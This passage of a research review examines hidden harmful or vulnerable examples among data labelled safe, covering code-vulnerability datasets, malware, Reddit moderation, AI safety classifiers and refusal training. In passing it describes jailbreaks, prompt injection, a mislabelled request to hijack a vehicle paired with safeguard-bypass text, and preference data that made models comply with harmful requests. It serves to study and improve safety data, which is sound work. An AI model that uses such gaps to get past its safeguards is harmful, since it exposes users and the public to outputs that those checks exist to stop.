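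The random forest itself must therefore have been different. Rescaling needs held-out data to estimate c, and the team took it from the training release, so the forest probably learned from fewer files. They also tuned each method separately. With so few flagged files, either difference could plausibly move AUC by 0.03. The change was not statistically significant, and the paper doesn't explain it, so the 0.733 is not evidence that rescaling improves a ranking.

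### PILOT

In *When Less is Enough*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied PILOT, a more elaborate two-step method, to individual functions. They describe their work as the first on PU learning for vulnerability detection, although the Firefox study had used PU methods a year earlier.

1. CodeBERT turns each function into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two functions can be calculated.
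2. For each unlabelled function, PILOT finds the closest 30% of the flagged functions and measures how far away they are. The unlabelled functions farthest from their flagged neighbours become the first negatives.
3. PILOT trains a classifier on the flagged functions and these negatives.
4. In up to five more rounds, it adds unlabelled functions that the classifier is confident about, as positives or negatives. These guessed labels are called pseudo-labels. Later additions count for less, with a weight that falls from 5/6 in the first round to 1/6 in the fifth.

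The training also includes terms that pull functions with the same label closer together, to limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels.

Wen and colleagues tested PILOT on the FFmpeg and QEMU part of Devign, on ReVeal and on Big-Vul. They kept the labels on a random 30% of the vulnerable training functions and treated all the other functions as unlabelled. The SCAR assumption therefore held by construction, at least for the functions the datasets label vulnerable. Somebody had already found and fixed every vulnerability whose label they hid, so the test provides little evidence about how PILOT performs on flaws that people tend to miss.

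PILOT had a higher F1 than the four other PU methods in the comparison, by 2.8 points on Devign, 18.4 on ReVeal and 18.9 on Big-Vul. But none of the four simply treated the unlabelled functions as negatives, the practice PU learning is meant to improve on. The four also did poorly. The table compares them with a program that marks every function vulnerable. That program's F1 can be calculated from the share of functions labelled vulnerable.

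| F1 | Devign | ReVeal | Big-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every function | about 62% | about 17% | about 10% |
| Best other PU method, 30% of positives labelled | 52.2% | 25.4% | 10.6% |
| PILOT, 30% of positives labelled | 55.0% | 43.8% | 29.6% |
| Best ordinary detector, all labels | 62.2% | 49.1% | 36.5% |
| PILOT, all positives labelled | 63.5% | 61.6% | 39.5% |

On Devign, PILOT with 30% of the positives labelled did worse than marking every example as vulnerable. On Big-Vul, the best competing method did barely better than marking every example as vulnerable, so PILOT's 18.9-point lead there is partly due to the weakness of the methods it was compared with.

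The last two rows are a better guide to practical use. PILOT had all the flagged functions and treated the rest as unlabelled, while the ordinary detectors treated the rest as negatives. PILOT's F1 was 1.3 points higher on Devign, 12.5 on ReVeal and 3.0 on Big-Vul. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of PU learning, because PILOT also uses a different training procedure. On Big-Vul, the best ordinary detector, LineVul, was more precise than PILOT (50.5% against 38.0%) but found fewer of the flagged functions.

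PILOT chose negatives much more accurately where vulnerable functions were rare. About 99% of the "high-quality" negatives it chose in ReVeal and Big-Vul were labelled non-vulnerable, compared with 75% in Devign. In Big-Vul, random choice would have given about 96%, so the distance rule removed roughly four fifths of the hidden positives that random choice would have included. In Devign, random choice would have given about 63%.

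Wen and colleagues also checked 200 Devign functions whose pseudo-label disagreed with the dataset's label. They concluded that the dataset had mislabelled 23 of them, of which four were empty and 19 unimplemented. The two examples they print had been labelled vulnerable, and the other 21 presumably had been too, since such functions contain little that could be vulnerable. PILOT thus helped to find functions wrongly labelled vulnerable, but there is no sign that any of the 23 was a vulnerability the dataset had missed.

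### Are reported vulnerabilities a random sample?

Wen and colleagues defend SCAR by arguing that whether programmers notice a vulnerability is usually independent of how the code is represented. Their example is division by zero, where the dangerous statement may be a tiny part of a function and hard for a model to recognise.

But a flaw can be hard for a model to detect and still be more likely to go unreported in some kinds of code than in others. The example is also a problem for PILOT, because if a flaw barely changes a function's representation, vulnerable and safe functions will be close together, and distance will be a poor way to choose negatives.

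Croft and colleagues showed that hidden vulnerabilities in Firefox differed from reported ones in type and location. The code probably reflects both. Two-stage learning did not detect these differences, since the share of vulnerabilities it found did not differ significantly from the baseline's for any type or folder.

The recall figures fit SCAR better. The Firefox baseline found 55.7% of the unflagged vulnerabilities and 53.4% of the reported ones, so the unflagged ones were no harder to detect overall. But in Devign, Le and colleagues found that LineVul was clearly better at detecting flagged functions than older, unflagged versions of the same functions. SCAR may be a tolerable approximation for whole files in one project but a poor one for functions from several projects.

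### When the positives are wrong

Both studies treat the flagged items as reliable, which is much easier to justify for Firefox because two people read the fix for each advisory and identified the vulnerable file by hand. Croft and colleagues worked with whole files partly because narrowing a flaw down to a function would have made the positive labels less certain.

Wen and colleagues relied on the datasets' existing labels, citing an audit that estimated that 80% of Devign's labels were accurate. Risse and colleagues later estimated that fewer than half of the flags were correct in both Devign and Big-Vul.

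If more than half the flagged functions are not vulnerable, PILOT's distances mainly measure how much a function resembles code that security commits change. Its first negatives are functions unlike that code, which could easily include a vulnerable function in an unusual part of a program. The test labels contain the same errors, so a model can score well by predicting which functions a fix would touch. PILOT's F1 gains may therefore be larger than its gains in finding vulnerabilities.

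### Malware and malicious domain names

*Where we're going, we don't need (negative) labels* (Elkind, 2024) makes the comparison missing from the main PILOT test. Elkind, chief data scientist at the web-filtering company DNSFilter, trained the same neural network in two ways. One version treated all unlabelled items as benign. The other used (TED)ⁿ, which repeatedly estimates the share of positives in the unlabelled pool, discards that share of the pool, starting with the highest-scoring items, and trains on the rest as negatives. The discarding and training step is CVIR, which did well in the image benchmark described earlier.

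The first dataset contained about 832,000 domain names generated by malware and 603,000 popular legitimate ones. Elkind hid between 5% and 55% of the malicious names, chosen at random, among the legitimate ones. (TED)ⁿ had a significantly lower error rate at every level, and its advantage was greatest when the pool contained many hidden positives. By most measures, it came close to a model trained on complete labels. Generated names often look like random keystrokes, so this is a fairly easy task and the method can readily identify hidden positives.

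The results were more mixed on EMBER, a collection of Windows programs. (TED)ⁿ significantly reduced the error rate at only five of the 11 levels of hidden malware, including the four highest (40% to 55%). Its cross-entropy was worse at every level because it made a few extremely confident mistakes, which that measure penalises heavily. Elkind suggests that a weaker model is less able to identify the hidden positives and may discard unusual benign programs by mistake. Vulnerable code is probably closer to this case than to the domain names.

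Another test pooled 300,000 EMBER files that really were unlabelled with 300,000 benign ones. (TED)ⁿ gave better probability estimates by two measures but worse ones by cross-entropy, and the difference in error rate was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

Even this test left out the malware that is hardest to detect. *EMBER* (2018), which introduced the dataset, counts a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors detected it, and as benign only if none did. *EMBERSim* (2023) reports that the unlabelled files appear to be spread evenly across detection counts. The unlabelled pool therefore probably included malware that only a few vendors recognised, while the test set had none. A model could become much better or worse at detecting such malware without its score changing.

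Elkind notes that the most effective attackers take great care to avoid detection, which is a good reason to doubt SCAR in security data. An earlier paper, *Contaminant Removal for Android Malware Detection Systems* (2017), nevertheless assumes SCAR when it uses PU learning to remove undetected malware from the benign training set. Under this assumption, an app's features have no effect on its chance of detection.

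### Learning from archives that contain only vulnerable code

*Applications of Positive Unlabeled (PU) and Negative Unlabeled (NU) Learning in Cybersecurity* (Dilworth and Gudla, 2024) describes PU learning as relatively underexplored in security. Some newer methods address the difficulties seen in the Firefox study. For example, *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) derives a risk estimate for data where positives are rare and some unlabelled positives are hard to tell from negatives.

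In *Cyber-JEV*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had 3,357 vulnerable functions from public archives, with no negatives, and a benchmark set with 197 vulnerable and 5,026 non-vulnerable functions. When they merged the two and trained an ordinary classifier, its AUC was 0.602, below the 0.688 from ranking functions by length. Every archive function was positive, so the classifier could learn the style of the source projects instead of the flaws. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning would not necessarily prevent this, because most PU methods also assume that flagged positives resemble the positives in the unlabelled pool.

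To solve this, they grouped each vulnerable function with its repaired version and up to two untouched functions from the same file. The model learns to score the vulnerable function above the others in its group. Since all of them come from the same project, recognising the project's style doesn't help. An untouched function may still contain a hidden flaw, but the model learns only to rank it below a function with a known flaw, not that it is safe. The model learns to classify functions as vulnerable or non-vulnerable only from the benchmark set.

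This raised AUC only slightly, from 0.804 with the benchmark set alone to 0.814. It had a larger effect on pairs of functions from before and after a fix. The model scored the vulnerable version higher in 47.6% of 271 pairs, up from 32.8% but still below the 50% expected from guessing. Zhao and colleagues argue that PU methods correct for the share of positives "without teaching patch sensitivity", the ability to tell a flawed function from its repaired version.

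They also tried using untouched functions as ordinary negatives. With up to two per group, the classifier ranked 55.7% of the pairs correctly. When they added all 39,402 untouched functions from the same files, the figure fell to 37.6%. They attribute the drop to the large number of negatives, which obscured the information from the repairs. They did not measure how many of those functions had hidden flaws.

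## Which harmful-content classifiers learn from unflagged examples, and how much harm do those hide?

Classifiers trained on moderators' decisions closely follow the Big-Vul pattern, because they treat every comment still online as harmless. Most classifiers that guard chatbots have better-supported negatives, because a person or a model judges each example, or the developers commission harmless examples. A few also use ordinary user traffic as "benign" data. Researchers who looked for harm in unflagged content found it in about 4% to 6% of Reddit comments and 3.4% of a sample of OpenAI's traffic.

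### Negatives that somebody judged

Aegis 2.0, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, is very different from Big-Vul. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how twelve annotators read prompts and conversations with language models. At least three of them labelled each item as "safe", "needs caution" or one of a list of risk categories, and the majority decided whether it was safe. The dataset has 34,248 items and 86,736 annotator judgements. At three judgements per item, these would cover about 28,900 items, so nobody seems to have labelled the 5,200 refusals that a model generated on request.

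The annotators judged each conversation as a whole. If they voted it safe, the model's answer was also labeled safe. If they voted it unsafe, three language models decided whether the answer was harmful or was a refusal of a harmful request. Ghosh and colleagues chose those three by how well their judgments correlated with the labels of an earlier moderation model, introduced in *WildGuard* (2024). A blind spot in the earlier model could therefore have carried over into the new labels.

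Annotators for Aegis 2.0 agreed only about 74% of the time, so many of the labels are debatable. But a "safe" label usually means that people read the item and found no harm in it, whereas nobody checked the untouched functions in Big-Vul for vulnerabilities.

OpenAI also relied on human judgement for its moderation system, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They randomly sampled the company's production traffic, the text its models handle in ordinary use, and masked personal information. Their latest classifier scored each sample. Annotators then labelled some samples chosen at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier's prediction was least certain. Using a model to choose what people label next is called active learning.

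A negative in this system is a sample in which an annotator found nothing undesired. The method can still miss a whole kind of harm for a while, because annotators see a harmful text that the current classifier scores near zero only if it is selected at random.

A language model can also judge the examples. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal signals while the model works. They trained it on more than a million labelled chunks of conversations in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. A judge model labels each chunk by answering a fixed series of questions about the developer's cyber policy, and when an answer is uncertain, it can follow both branches. If the branches end in different answers, the chunk stays unlabelled and is used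 in training only as context.

This rule keeps doubtful cases from becoming "safe" examples. It also makes the test easier, because the probe's 93.1% detection rate covers only chunks that the judge could label. The EMBER malware test similarly left out programs that only a few antivirus vendors had flagged.

### Negatives written to be harmless

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), learn mostly from synthetic text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as methods for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests in all these categories, then harmful and harmless answers to each request. The team translated and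 rephrased these to produce more examples.

To limit false alarms, they also added a pool of harmless requests and answers, which they say came from outside contractors and contains no production data. A contractor asked for ordinary questions has little reason to request help with a chemical weapon, so these negatives are much less likely to hide harmful examples than random traffic would be, and they do not fit the Big-Vul pattern.

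WildGuard's training data are also mostly synthetic, with 85% generated by GPT-4, according to Ghosh and colleagues. They also found that suicide, self-harm and the sexual abuse of children are poorly represented in the dataset. Such a gap does less damage than a hidden positive would, because it doesn't teach the classifier that the content is safe.

A model asked for safe text may still write something unsafe. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as they had in their labelled training set. They labelled most of them by what the prompt had asked for, without checking what the model had written, and adding them made the classifier worse. A conversation started with a harmful goal can also contain harmless answers, such as refusals, so Alfano and colleagues label each chunk separately.

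Other developers use an earlier classifier to label training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 that learned from the scores of an older constitutional classifier. These scores are "soft" labels, so an example with a score of 0.3 counts as 30% harmful. Labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about equally well. Soft labels preserve the older classifier's uncertainty, but if it scored a harmful exchange near zero, the probe learned to treat that exchange as harmless.

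### Comments that moderators left online

Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) published the collection of removed Reddit comments that Kim and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues later used. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert report in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* that their 24-hour check found 4.6 million removed comments between May 2016 and March 2017.

About 1.05 million of the removed comments, or 23%, were replies to other removed comments. The researchers discarded these replies because moderators had told them that removing a comment sometimes removes its replies automatically, so a reply might have broken no rule. The comparable examples in Big-Vul are functions changed along with a faulty one, which the dataset keeps as positives.

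For each of the 100 communities with the most removals, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert trained a classifier on the removed comments and an equal number of random comments that were still online. They used the online comments as negatives without reviewing them, as Big-Vul does with its unflagged examples.

The closest match to Big-Vul is NormVio, which Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) present in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*. They matched each removed comment with up to two conversations from the same post that moderators had left alone, much as Big-Vul takes its negatives from the files a fix modified. NormVio has about 20,000 conversations that end in a removed comment and 32,000 that do not.

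NormVio's positives are well supported, because it includes a removed comment only if a moderator replied with the number or exact wording of the broken rule. As in PrimeVul, the negatives did not have to meet a comparable standard. It is hard to say whether they hide more violations than random comments would. They could hide more, because a post that attracts one rule-breaking comment may well attract others, or fewer, because at least one moderator had visited the post.

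NormVio's creators also trained a model to decide whether a comment breaks a particular rule. They made some of the negative examples by pairing a removed comment with a randomly chosen rule from the same community, other than the one the moderator cited. If a comment broke two rules and the moderator cited only one, pairing it with the other would label a real violation as a negative.

### User traffic as benign data

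*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes in Google's Gemini models that are trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts and the "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. A further benign training set combines random coding and chat traffic from ordinary users with data from Gemini's own training. The description of this set mentions removing personal information but not checking for attacks, so the set appears to fit the Big-Vul pattern.

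Attack requests hidden in the unflagged traffic probably have little effect on training. Requests for help with a cyberattack should be rare in random coding and chat traffic, and the positives are collected separately, so missing a few attacks in the traffic does not reduce the number of known ones. The probe also learns the boundary from expert-labelled hard negatives.

The effect on test scores could be larger. The test includes random coding prompts from another Google service, and every alarm on them counts as a false positive. The classifiers in the comparison had false-positive rates of 0.1% to 1.9% on these prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a real attack, a perfect classifier would have a measured false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same as the best probe. Kramár and colleagues weight false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they choose a threshold,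 so a few hidden attacks in the validation data could raise it.

Sharma and colleagues kept production traffic out of their benign pool but used it to measure how many extra refusals the classifiers caused. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, though some of those extra refusals may have been correct.

| Training data | Described by | Source of the negatives | Big-Vul pattern? |
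|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Ghosh and colleagues | Human judgements, plus a jury of models for some answers | No |
| OpenAI's moderation data | Markov and colleagues | Human judgements of selected traffic | No |
| Cyber-misuse probe | Alfano and colleagues | A model's judgements, without the doubtful cases | No |
| Constitutional classifiers | Sharma and colleagues | Synthetic examples and contractors' harmless data | No |
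| WildGuard | *WildGuard* | Mostly GPT-4 output | No |
| Probe for Claude Sonnet 4 | *Constitutional Classifiers++* | An earlier classifier's scores | No, but it can inherit that classifier's mistakes |
| Gemini probes | Kramár and colleagues | Random traffic and expert-labelled hard negatives | In part |
| Removed Reddit comments | Chandrasekharan and Gilbert | Random comments still online | Yes |
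| NormVio | Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues | Conversations from the same post with no removal | Yes |

### Counting the violations left on Reddit

The Reddit datasets do not show how many violations are among their negatives. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) measured this in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*. They looked for breaches of eight "macro norms", rules most large Reddit communities enforce, such as those against personal attacks, bigotry and pornographic links. They used classifiers to find likely violations and people to confirm them, because most comments are harmless and reading a random sample would have been slow.

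1. They trained 97 classifiers, one for each community in the older collection that still existed. Each learned from that community's removed comments and an equal number of comments still online.
2. They drew 5,000 random comments from each community, all still online, for a total of 485,000. They marked a comment as suspicious if at least 80 of the 97 classifiers would have removed it.
3. Crowd workers who had passed a training test read 32 suspicious comments from each community. Three people judged each comment, and the majority decided which norms it broke, if any.
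4. The first author read a sample of comments below the threshold and found that about 1% were violations.
5. The team combined these rates, giving larger communities more weight, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times on resampled data to obtain confidence intervals.

They then repeated this for the last three weeks of December 2020, using 188,000 comments and giving the crowd workers eight suspicious ones per community to read.

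The classifiers in the first step have the same flaw the study measures, because their negatives are unreviewed comments. The readings in the third and fourth steps correct for this. Only about one in five suspicious comments was a violation.

In 2016–17, 6.25% of the comments still online were violations (95% confidence interval 5.36% to 7.13%). In December 2020, the figure was 4.28% (2.50% to 6.26%). Both are hidden-positive rates (h), because they are shares of the comments that moderators had not removed. The abstract slightly misstates them as shares of "all comments".

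The introduction gives different figures, 6.39% and 4.44%, which may come from an earlier run of the resampling. A change of denominator does not explain them, because including the removed comments and their violations would raise 6.25% to about 6.5%. The introduction also puts the number of violations still online at over 16 million, which is 6.39% of the 252.6 million comments left online, whereas 6.25% would be 15.8 million.

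Moderators had removed 4.86% of all violations in 2016–17 and 10.54% in 2020, while the rest stayed online. These percentages are label frequencies (c), and both are well below the 20% in the running example. Facebook's own documents, which a whistleblower made public, give a similar figure of 3–5% for hate speech.

### How far to trust the Reddit figures

Park and colleagues report a recall of 0.99 for their classifiers, but they seem to have misread their own check. They found that 1% of the comments below the threshold were violations, whereas recall is the share of all violations that the classifiers marked. In one round of the resampling for the community r/videos, the classifiers marked 25% of the comments, and about 20% of those were violations, or 5% of all comments. The violations they missed made up another 0.75% of all comments, so recall was about 87%. The final estimates already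 account for the missed violations.

That allowance is based on little data. One passage gives the number of comments read below the threshold as 400, and another as 1,000. If it was 400, the first author found about four violations, and the true share of violations among such comments could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%.

Even so, the check gives a rare measurement of harm among items that a classifier has passed. Using only comments below the threshold as negatives would lower the hidden-positive rate from about 6% to about 1%. In r/videos, it would also discard a quarter of the negatives, and four fifths of the discarded comments would be harmless. A classifier would need those harmless but suspicious-looking comments to learn the boundary between harmful and harmless.

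The count probably misses many violations. The crowd workers read each comment without its conversation, so they could not recognise abuse that depends on context. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert also derived the eight norms from removed comments, by taking those on which at least 85 of their 100 classifiers agreed and sorting them into topics. A kind of abuse that moderators hardly ever remove would not have produced a topic, so nobody would have looked for it.

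The count may be too high in other ways, because some communities permit content that the eight norms forbid, such as inflammatory claims in a political forum. Park and colleagues still found a rate of 5.26% for 2016–17 after leaving out the communities devoted to politics or adult content.

Violations made up 0.90% of the remaining comments in r/AskHistorians and 14.46% in r/politics. A classifier trained on r/politics would therefore have about 16 times the rate of hidden positives among its negatives as one trained on r/AskHistorians, even though both were built by the same procedure. Communities with more moderators per comment had fewer violations among their remaining comments.

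The removals also cover much more than the eight norms. By the study's figures, moderators removed about 0.8 million violations of those norms in 2016–17, out of some 2.8 million removed comments in the collection. They must have removed the other 70% or so for other reasons, mostly the rules of a particular community. Moderators of r/science, for instance, remove comments that do not discuss the science. A general abuse detector trained on this collection would therefore learn from wrong flags as well as hidden positives, as in Big-Vul.

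### Removal rates by kind of violation

If every violation had the same chance of removal, as the SCAR assumption requires, moderators would have removed about 4.86% of each kind. To test this, Park and colleagues had annotators classify 776 removed comments from 2016–17 in the same way as comments that moderators had left up.

| Kind of violation, 2016–17 | Share removed | Left online for each one removed |
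|---|---|---|
| Pornographic links | 34.53% | 1.9 |
| Abuse or criticism of moderators | 26.17% | 2.8 |
| Accusing someone of being too sensitive | 12.87% | 6.8 |
| Inflammatory political claims | 4.30% | 22 |
| Misogynistic or vulgar slurs | 4.13% | 23 |
| All eight kinds | 4.86% | 20 |

Reddit moderators removed pornographic links at more than eight times the rate of misogynistic or vulgar slurs, which violates the assumption that all harmful comments are equally likely to be flagged (SCAR, "selected completely at random"). An ideal classifier trained on these removals would score a comment that certainly contains such a slur lower than one with a 13% chance of containing a pornographic link.

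Park and colleagues suggest that pornography is easy to catch automatically because a simple filter can match the web address. Moderators may also worry that Reddit will act against a community that leaves it up. In 2020 the removal rate for such links had risen to 45.04%, and the rates for nearly every other kind had risen too.

The highest removal rates are imprecise. Pornographic links and abuse of moderators each made up less than 1% of the violations left online, so the crowd workers probably saw only a handful of either. Both are also too rare to affect the overall rate much. Personal attacks made up about half of the violations left online, and inflammatory political claims another 30%. The removal rate for political claims is close to the average, and the rate for personal attacks can't be far above it. Treating removals as random would therefore cause less error for the common kinds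 of violation than one would expect from the table, unless some forms of personal attack are much easier to overlook than others.

Another comparison in the study seems to count against SCAR, though more weakly. Violations left online were easier to read than removed comments and scored much higher on a measure of emotional language. But the removed comments included those that broke only local rules, so the difference may come from spam or off-topic remarks.

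### Harm in OpenAI's traffic

Markov and colleagues give the corresponding figures for traffic through language models, from an experiment comparing active learning with random sampling. They trained a classifier on 6,000 labelled public examples, used it to score 500,000 production samples, and sent about 2,000 of these to annotators. They added the new labels to the training set and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. In a parallel run, they chose the 2,000 samples at random.

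| Label | Random samples | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful content with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% |

If OpenAI had used random traffic as negatives without reading it, 3.4% of those examples would have been positives under its own policy. The samples date from 2022 or earlier, when far fewer people used language models, so today's rate could be quite different.

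The overall figure matters less to someone building a classifier for a single category. About one random sample in 70 contained sexual content, but only about one in 3,000 contained hateful threats. A builder with several thousand known threats could add 100,000 unread samples as negatives and mislabel only about 30 threats. Those 30 would be a serious problem for a builder with only 50 known threats.

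The hidden-positive rate depends heavily on how the builder chose the pool. About 40% of the samples in the active-learning column were undesired, because the classifier had picked them for being suspicious or uncertain. If a company's annotators read only half of such a queue and the company treated the unread, unflagged half as safe, about 40% of that half would be hidden positives, even though nearly 97% of the overall traffic was clean.

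From about 6,000 labelled samples, active learning found roughly 2,400 undesired examples, while random sampling found about 200. Classifiers trained on the actively selected samples also improved more in every category. But only the random samples can be used to estimate how common harm is in the traffic.

### A hijacking request labelled benign

Inherited labels can also hide harm, as Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) found when they audited their own work in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model obeys the attacker. The paper's test corpus has 3,479 malicious and 1,521 benign records. Their labels came from the source collections or templates, and nobody had checked them independently.

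One version of their detector flagged 178 records labeled benign, including 143 that a simpler set of rules had not flagged. The researchers read eight of the 143, chosen at random. Four were ordinary questions, such as how to repair a cracked pipe. But one explicitly asked for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, followed by text meant to get past a model's safeguards, so its benign label was wrong. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which the corpus has no label for.

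Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş say that two anomalies in eight are not an estimate of the error rate. One clearly wrong label in eight is compatible with an error rate anywhere from under 1% to about half of the 143. The detector had already marked these records as suspicious, so the rate among all benign records is probably much lower.

Copied texts in the corpus could also multiply such errors. Nearly half of the benign records, 747 of the 1,521, are copies of other benign texts inside a fixed template that imitates a tool call. If a harmful request enters the corpus as "benign", each copy keeps that label and adds another hidden positive. A detector that correctly flags them all is then scored as making several false alarms instead of one.

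## Does the same problem arise when a model is trained to refuse?

It can, though the damage works differently. Developers teach a chat model to refuse by training it on requests marked as harmful, paired with refusals, and other requests, paired with helpful answers. If a harmful request is left unmarked, the model may learn from an answer that complies with it.

### How developers assemble refusal training sets

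*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a set of 10,000 records for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate written answers. Half the prompts come from two safety collections, WildJailbreak and PKU-SafeRLHF. The other half come from general instruction sets (Alpaca, UltraChat and Dolly) and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A language model writes the answers, and its instructions label each prompt "safety" or "general" according to the collection it came from.

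Other projects also treat examples as harmless because of their source. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) takes 10,000 UltraChat examples "as safe samples". *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) takes half its harmless prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection, and half from OR-Bench, whose prompts are harmless but look risky. Unless somebody has screened a general collection for harm, its prompts are unflagged negatives, much like the untouched functions in Big-Vul.

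A harmful request among them teaches the model to comply only if its answer complies. The number of such lessons is

harmful answers = N × h × q,

where N is the number of general examples, h is the hidden-positive rate among their requests, and q is the share of those harmful requests that get a compliant answer. With 5,000 general examples, an h of 1% and a q of 20%, the model would see ten. These rates are only illustrative. School mathematics problems should contain no harmful requests, while prompts from real users could contain more than 1%. If a well-guarded model writes the answers, q may be close to zero.

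Some cleaning steps raise q. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) takes its general data from Dolci, an open training set, and removes every answer that opens with a refusal. Suppose such a set has 50 harmful requests and the model that wrote the answers refused 40 of them. The filter deletes those 40 and keeps the ten that the model answered.

### Training on an answer instead of a label

A classifier learns from one number per example, so correcting a hidden positive means changing a 0 to a 1. A chat model learns to make each successive word of the answer more likely, so somebody has to delete the example or write a refusal to replace the answer.

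The same request can be a good or a bad training example, depending on the answer. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) isolates the effect of harmful answers on a model's weights by comparing training sets that have the same harmful prompts and differ only in whether the answers comply or refuse.

A chat model can also stop refusing while it still recognises harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this with activation probes. Before fine-tuning, the probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.998). As the title indicates, the distinction remained decodable after fine-tuning had weakened the refusals. A moderation classifier has no separate refusal behaviour, so wrong labels directly damage its recognition of harm.

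### What preference training adds

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train the model on preferences between answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example has a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The training reduces

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))]),

where π is the model's probability for an answer, π_ref is the probability under a fixed earlier version, β sets how strongly the training holds the model to that version, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula rewards the model for favouring the chosen answer over the rejected one by more than the earlier version did. Nothing in it depends on whether either answer is safe.

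If a model has learned to comply with harmful requests, DPO can undo this when the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies, but reinforces it when the preference is reversed. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found several reversed pairs in Dolci's preference data. They trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on these data, and the models complied with more harmful requests after DPO than before.

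The models trained with DPO also refused fewer harmless requests, so DPO seems to have made them more willing to answer in general. The samples that reward unsafe compliance may be only part of the cause. Of the methods Bhalla and colleagues tried, adding a term to the training objective that rewards appropriate refusals worked best. It was the only one that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without adding needless ones.

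Cleaning the preference data alone may come too late. After the team filtered out preference examples that rewarded questionable fan fiction, DPO still tended to make the model write more of it. They then found many more such examples in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage.

### Audits of safety datasets

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, searched for wrong labels in datasets meant for training harmless language models. Their algorithm turns each text into a list of numbers and compares its label with the labels of the most similar texts. It estimates how many labels are wrong from the pattern of agreement, then flags those that least match the labels of similar texts. It flagged an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 sets.

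They also trained classifiers on the original and the corrected labels. The table gives the accuracy of BERT, a small language model, on test items whose original and corrected labels agree.

| Dataset | Labels flagged as wrong | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU SafeRLHF | 4.5% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 7.0% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.4% | 82.1% | 82.9% |
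| Anthropic Harmless | 15.1% | 48.0% | 63.2% |

The gains are about one percentage point or less, except on Anthropic Harmless. The classifiers judge conversations, so the results do not show how the errors would affect a chat model's refusals.

The error rates are also uncertain, because people checked the algorithm only on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. They re-read 1,000 comments whose toxicity labels the algorithm had flagged and 1,000 whose labels it had not, and found 415 wrong labels in the first group and 189 in the second. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm detects 69% of errors, but flagged comments make up half of this sample and only 4.8% of the dataset. With the two groups weighted by their real sizes, the algorithm detects about 10% of errors, and about 20% of all labels are wrong by the checkers' standard. The checkers may have been stricter or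 more lenient than the original raters.

Most of the flagged comments had been labelled non-toxic. The algorithm relabelled 903 of them as "toxic", and the checkers agreed with 342 of those changes. The flagged comments therefore included many hidden positives, but automatically correcting every flagged label would have introduced more errors than it removed.

The poor result on Anthropic Harmless has a simpler cause. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two answers. Zhu and colleagues labelled the other answer "harmless", even if both were harmful. They estimate that these labels contain almost no information about which conversations are safe. The classifier trained on them did no better than chance.

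Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, reviewed about 4,200 of the conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. They judged 43.7% harmful and 44.5% unhelpful, for example because the model had failed to understand the question. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model had refused or explained the problem with the request.

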